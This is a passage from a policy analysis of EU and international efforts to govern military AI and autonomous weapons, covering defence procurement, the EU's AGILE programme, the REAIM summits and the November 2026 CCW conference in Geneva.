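Goussac and Boulanin take this pressure seriously. Armed forces designed their buying procedures for large hardware such as the F-35 fighter, which the US Air Force conceived in the mid-1990s and received in 2011. Software would be obsolete long before such a process ended. Many governments are therefore working more closely with suppliers, buying in small, repeated steps and trying new ways to check that a system is lawful, safe and reliable. Goussac and Boulanin fear that officials in a hurry will drop the checks that put their legal duties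 and political promises into practice.

They propose building requirements for responsible use into procurement. If a defence ministry decides what human control it needs before it invites bids, suppliers can design for it instead of adding it later at greater cost. The ministry can then specify in the contract what the supplier must prove and who is responsible for which failures. Public guidance could translate principles such as reliability into acceptable error rates, documentation requirements and test procedures. This might save time, because suppliers would no longer have to guess what the ministry wants.

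This is more practical than much of the 2020 report, since a ministry can rewrite its contracts without asking 26 other governments. It also needs people who can tell whether a supplier's claims are true, and Goussac and Boulanin acknowledge that armed forces are short of them. The 2020 recommendations were for EU institutions and member states, while those of 2026 are for states in general, with case studies from Ukraine, the United States and the United Kingdom, all outside the EU.

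The EU is trying to speed up defence development with AGILE, a €115 million programme for small and medium-sized companies that develop new defence products. Parliament approved it on 6 October 2026 by 536 votes to 101, with 16 abstentions (The Brussels Times, *MEPs approve €115m defence fund to fast-track tech from lab to battlefield*, 2026), and the governments adopted it six days later. The Commission plans to support 20 to 30 projects and cover up to 100% of their eligible costs. It aims to award grants within four months and get products to armed forces within one to three years, which is very fast for European defence.

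The negotiations over AGILE show that the wording on human control still depends heavily on who drafts it. The European Commission apparently proposed no specific exclusion for autonomous weapons. The governments added one in the Council of the European Union's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), which would have barred support for lethal autonomous systems "outside a responsible chain of human command and control" and for those that forces cannot use in compliance with humanitarian law. This was in some ways broader than the Defence Fund's rule because it did not mention strikes against humans. But almost any weapon an army fields is under some commander, so a chain of command is easier to demonstrate than meaningful control over each choice of target.

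The final text, in the Council of the European Union's *Letter to the Chairs of the European Parliament's SEDE and ITRE Committees* (2026), returned to the Defence Fund's formula of "meaningful human control", with the same exception for early warning and countermeasures. Parliament had fought for that formula in 2019 and was probably responsible for its return. Companies can now follow one rule for both programmes, though it is still ambiguous in the same ways.

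The legislators also specified in the final text that the check should not place an undue administrative burden on applicants or delay the programme. The Commission may award a grant based on an applicant's own declaration that it meets the eligibility criteria, which appear to include the exclusion of autonomous weapons. As a safeguard, the Commission must complete a full evaluation before it pays, and must end the agreement if the company does not qualify. But the evaluation should take no more than four months from the application deadline, and the names of the outside experts who help with it will remain secret.

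The principles for choosing among eligible projects also omit human control. They cover how disruptive a product is, the quality of the proposal, and its military impact, including cost, speed of delivery and, where relevant, cybersecurity. A company that has carefully planned how an operator will supervise its drone gains no explicit advantage over one that has done the minimum. AGILE will pay for field tests in realistic conditions, which Boulanin and colleagues would surely have welcomed, but mainly to improve products and help armed forces decide whether to buy them. It will also pay companies to adapt civilian technology for defence, moving products outside the scope of the AI Act.

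AGILE is much smaller than the Defence Fund, whose budget the Council of the European Union puts at €7.3 billion, and it runs only through 2027. Its procedures may last longer, because the Commission must assess whether future programmes should adopt the accelerated awards. The Commission's report must cover matters such as small companies' participation and how far armed forces and industry take up the products, but the legislators did not ask it to examine how well the check on autonomous weapons worked. The first call for proposals should open in early 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches €115m bid to fast-track defence innovation by smaller firms* (2026). The Commission could still use the detailed award criteria to ask applicants how a person will control what they build.

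## The EU in international talks on military AI since 2020

Boulanin and colleagues expected a more coherent European position to have more influence in international talks. This is hard to test directly, because the 27 governments have so far agreed only on very general points, and nobody knows what a detailed common position would have achieved. But it is possible to see who led the main initiatives after 2020, whether EU members supported them as a group, and what happened when other powers resisted.

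### Principles from NATO and Washington

NATO acted first, in October 2021, when its defence ministers adopted an AI strategy with six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the mitigation of bias. The last five correspond closely to the principles the Pentagon had adopted in February 2020, and lawfulness is the main addition. Twenty-one EU members agreed to the text as NATO allies. The other six, Austria, Cyprus, Finland, Ireland, Malta and Sweden, were outside the alliance at the time, and the EU itself had no part in the decision.

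Boulanin and colleagues feared in 2020 that European governments would adopt American ideas for lack of their own, and this is roughly what happened. It did little harm in this case, because most European governments would have accepted the American principles anyway, and such broad principles require very little of an army until someone turns them into tests and procedures.

In February 2023 the US State Department presented a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and in November it published a revised version with ten non-binding measures. Governments that endorse the declaration say they will conduct legal reviews, train the people who use military AI, test systems throughout their life cycles and be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The revision dropped a passage on keeping human control over the use of nuclear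 weapons. All 27 EU members have signed the declaration, according to the European Union's 2025 *Joint EU Reply to UNGA Resolution 79/239*.

EU governments therefore share commitments on legal reviews and testing, two of the subjects on which Boulanin and colleagues wanted common European standards. But they made these commitments individually, in a document that the United States had drafted.

### Three summits and a UN resolution

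Individual member states did much more than the EU to lead the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands started the series in The Hague in February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul in September 2024, and Spain hosted the third in A Coruña in February 2026. Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners attend, and the resulting texts are not binding.

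About 60 governments endorsed the "Call to Action" from The Hague, including the United States and China. A similar number supported the "Blueprint for Action" from Seoul, but China did not. In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed the final text by the end of the summit. They included France, Germany and the Netherlands, but not the United States or China.

All 27 EU members endorsed the first two texts, making up nearly half of the supporters of each. This is the best evidence that European unity strengthens such texts, though it does so by adding endorsements. It did not keep China's support in 2024 or US support in 2026.

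The texts also became more specific as support fell. In The Hague, governments mostly agreed that the subject was important and that humans remain responsible. By A Coruña, endorsing the text meant supporting risk assessments, thorough testing, clear chains of command and sharing information about national oversight. Some governments may have refused because this was a larger commitment. But the US government had also changed in January 2025, so the added detail cannot explain the whole decline.

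The Netherlands and South Korea also led the work on UN General Assembly resolution 79/239, which affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against and 5 abstentions. The EU can speak in the Assembly but not vote, and its 27 members are far short of a majority there.

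An Asian co-sponsor probably helped to win support in other regions. Badell and Schmitt found that some EU governments had feared an EU label would put off partners there, and the Dutch experience suggests that this fear had some basis. The Netherlands, a medium-sized country with a well-chosen partner, got a text through the General Assembly without first settling a detailed position with the 26 other EU governments.

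### What the EU said for itself

In its short joint reply to the Secretary-General's request, the EU said that military AI must comply with the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law, and that people must always retain judgement and control over the use of force. It praised the REAIM summits and the American declaration, and thanked Spain for organising the next summit, which it still expected to take place in 2025.

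AI can sort data from drones and satellites faster than people can, improve logistics and make operations more precise. But it shortens the time in which a force observes, interprets, decides and acts. The EU warned that AI analyses might not match what the armed forces intend, which could cause misperceptions and unintended escalation. It also warned that speed makes human control harder to maintain.

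The EU identified a real problem but did not propose a way to deal with it. It did not suggest a minimum time for an operator to check a target, for example, or say which decisions are too important to speed up. It mentioned legal reviews and testing only indirectly, by praising texts that cover them. The three partners in the hypothetical case of the retrained target-finder would learn that a human must control the use of force, but not whether their updated software needs another review. The reply ends by calling for international cooperation to study the effects of military AI and "possible governance frameworks".

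The EU had been more specific in one respect in 2019, when its delegation in Geneva said that commanders should understand how a system works. That statement covered only autonomous weapons, and it is harder to be precise about all military AI. Still, the joint reply came five years after Boulanin and colleagues had called for expert work on law, ethics and safety, and it shows no sign of results from such work.

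### The November 2026 conference in Geneva

European influence faced its hardest test at the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which began in Geneva on 16 November 2026. The expert group on autonomous weapons had completed three years of work on 4 September, when it adopted a report by consensus. According to a United Nations transcript, its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, then presented the report to the conference's preparatory committee. The group had agreed on a "set of elements" for a possible instrument, and the conference had to decide whether to start negotiating one.

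The EU members Austria, Belgium and Ireland joined Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due the same year, according to Magnus Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group that supports a treaty. His *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) reports that Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador due to chair one of the conference's main committees, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of the next two years.

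France and Germany did not co-sponsor the proposal of the seven. Since 2021 they had favoured a two-part approach, in which states would outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and would regulate other autonomous weapons. In 2022 Finland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, along with Norway, joined them in a paper on these lines. This went well beyond the political declaration that France and Germany had wanted in 2018. But few armies would want a weapon that nobody commands, so the ban would restrict them little, and most of the effect would depend on how strict the regulation was.

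Before anyone could discuss these differences, Russia tried to limit when the EU could speak. The EU has attended meetings under the convention as an observer since 1995, and in recent years it had often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia wanted all observers, including civil society groups, to speak in a single session at the end of the day and only "in a non-politicised manner". If any state complained that an observer had broken this condition, the session would have to stop. Two smaller meetings, on mines and on explosive remnants of war, had ended on 12 and 13 November without adopting their agendas because of this demand.

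Ireland, which held the Council presidency, said Russia's conditions would amount to "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. Germany and other EU members argued that one delegation should not be able to take over the powers of the conference president. The United States, the United Kingdom and Panama also objected. Russia still blocked the agenda on the opening day, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported.

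EU members clearly acted together in this dispute. The practical stakes for Europe were modest, since all 27 are parties to the convention and Ireland could presumably have read out an EU statement under its own name. Russia's effort shows that the EU's common voice on Ukraine annoyed Moscow, but not that it influenced Moscow.

The EU delegation's contributions on weapons law were mild. In a working paper for the November 2025 annual meeting of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the European Union (2025) and eight neighbouring countries called the convention an essential part of humanitarian law and urged more states to join. A year earlier, five candidate countries and Iceland had aligned themselves with the EU's statement, *CCW Conference 2024* (European Union, 2024). An EU position therefore attracts some countries beyond the 27 members, but these are mostly governments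 that hope to join the EU or already work closely with it, and they were not the ones blocking a treaty.

Once delegates began discussing the substance, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). About a dozen states wanted it within a year. The United States instead proposed five years of discussion on optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). By Thursday evening, all the main provisions of the draft mandate were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark text not yet agreed.

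On Friday and through the night, the majority gave up one point after another. The planned protocol became an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the draft still provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions, and by half past three the draft contained neither. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow permitting negotiations of any kind. Løvold's account relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, but news agencies confirm the result.

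The conference decided that states would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, but left open whether it would be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" while admitting that others might view it less favourably, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

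Nakamitsu's view is defensible, because the expert group's previous mandate had run out and the talks might have ended. States also now have a date by which to produce an instrument, although its contents are undecided. But "elaborate" is a weaker commitment than "negotiate", and because consensus is required, Russia or the United States can still block a binding text in 2028.

A common EU position would probably not have changed the outcome. Løvold names no EU government among those that weakened the mandate, and Russia was refusing a word that most participants had accepted. Adding France and Germany to the sponsors would have given the majority more weight, but Russia would still have had its veto. European unity would matter more in a forum that can decide by vote or in a treaty process limited to willing states. Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, told a radio interviewer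 before the conference that Norway and others should prepare such a process, modelled on the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

The mine treaty is no longer an encouraging example for the EU, however. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all of which border Russia, announced in 2025 that they would leave it because of the Russian threat. Governments that want to be able to use mines again may well hesitate to accept new limits on autonomous weapons.

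### Washington's turn towards speed

The United States had already opposed a treaty in 2018, when it considered any concrete measure premature. Its attitude to responsible use changed more, since it had promoted such use with its own principles in 2020 and its declaration in 2023.

In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy that put speed first. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite behave as its users intend. He also ordered officials to write permission for "any lawful use" into AI contracts. The following month he clashed with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, over contractual limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When the company refused to give up the limits, Hegseth moved to label it a risk to the military supply chain.

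The SIPRI report defined responsible use as having legal, ethical and safety parts. A contract for "any lawful use" keeps only the legal part and leaves the armed forces to decide about ethics and safety. The law may still require considerable care, but states disagree about how much human control it requires over autonomous weapons, so a supplier who relies on the law alone has little assurance of that control.

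Events have partly confirmed the report's 2020 warning about what rivalry with China could push the United States to do. Hegseth argues that speed is needed to win a race. His strategy accepts more risk, but that is not the same as giving up human control, and the strategy does not show how American forces use their weapons in practice.

The EU has so far kept its demand for human control, at least on paper. It repeated the demand in the 2025 reply, and its legislators wrote "meaningful human control" into AGILE in 2026. The strongest pressure on that demand now seems to come from Russia's war rather than from the rivalry between the United States and China, which Boulanin and colleagues emphasised. The five withdrawals from the mine treaty show that such pressure can quickly undo a humanitarian commitment that once looked settled.

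### Three views of European leadership

Outside experts disagree about what the EU can still do. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs predicted in a 2024 paper that coalitions would form around different models of governance, with no single set of global rules. The A Coruña summit fits this forecast, because a smaller group agreed on more detailed principles without the United States or China. Such a coalition could help its members buy compatible systems and compare legal reviews, but it would do much less to restrain countries outside it, including those that most worried Boulanin and colleagues.

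Romansky was more hopeful in 2025 that the AI Act's attention to risk could help global talks. The act, which bans a few practices and regulates high-risk ones, somewhat resembles the French and German idea of outlawing some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. A graded scheme would also let governments treat maintenance software more lightly than target-finding software. But a better way of sorting risks would hardly have saved the Geneva talks, because Russia rejected negotiations as such. Romansky's suggestion is more promising for the REAIM summits, where the participants have already accepted the need for risk assessments and have to decide what these should contain.

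The International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS), an Estonian think tank, puts European capability first in its 2026 assessment, an understandable priority in a country that borders Russia. Capability also gives a government influence, because one that builds its own military AI can decide how much control its operators keep, while one that depends on American software may have to accept the supplier's design. But capability alone does not produce restraint. The United States has more of it than any European country, and in 2026 it used its position in Geneva to argue for optional guidelines.
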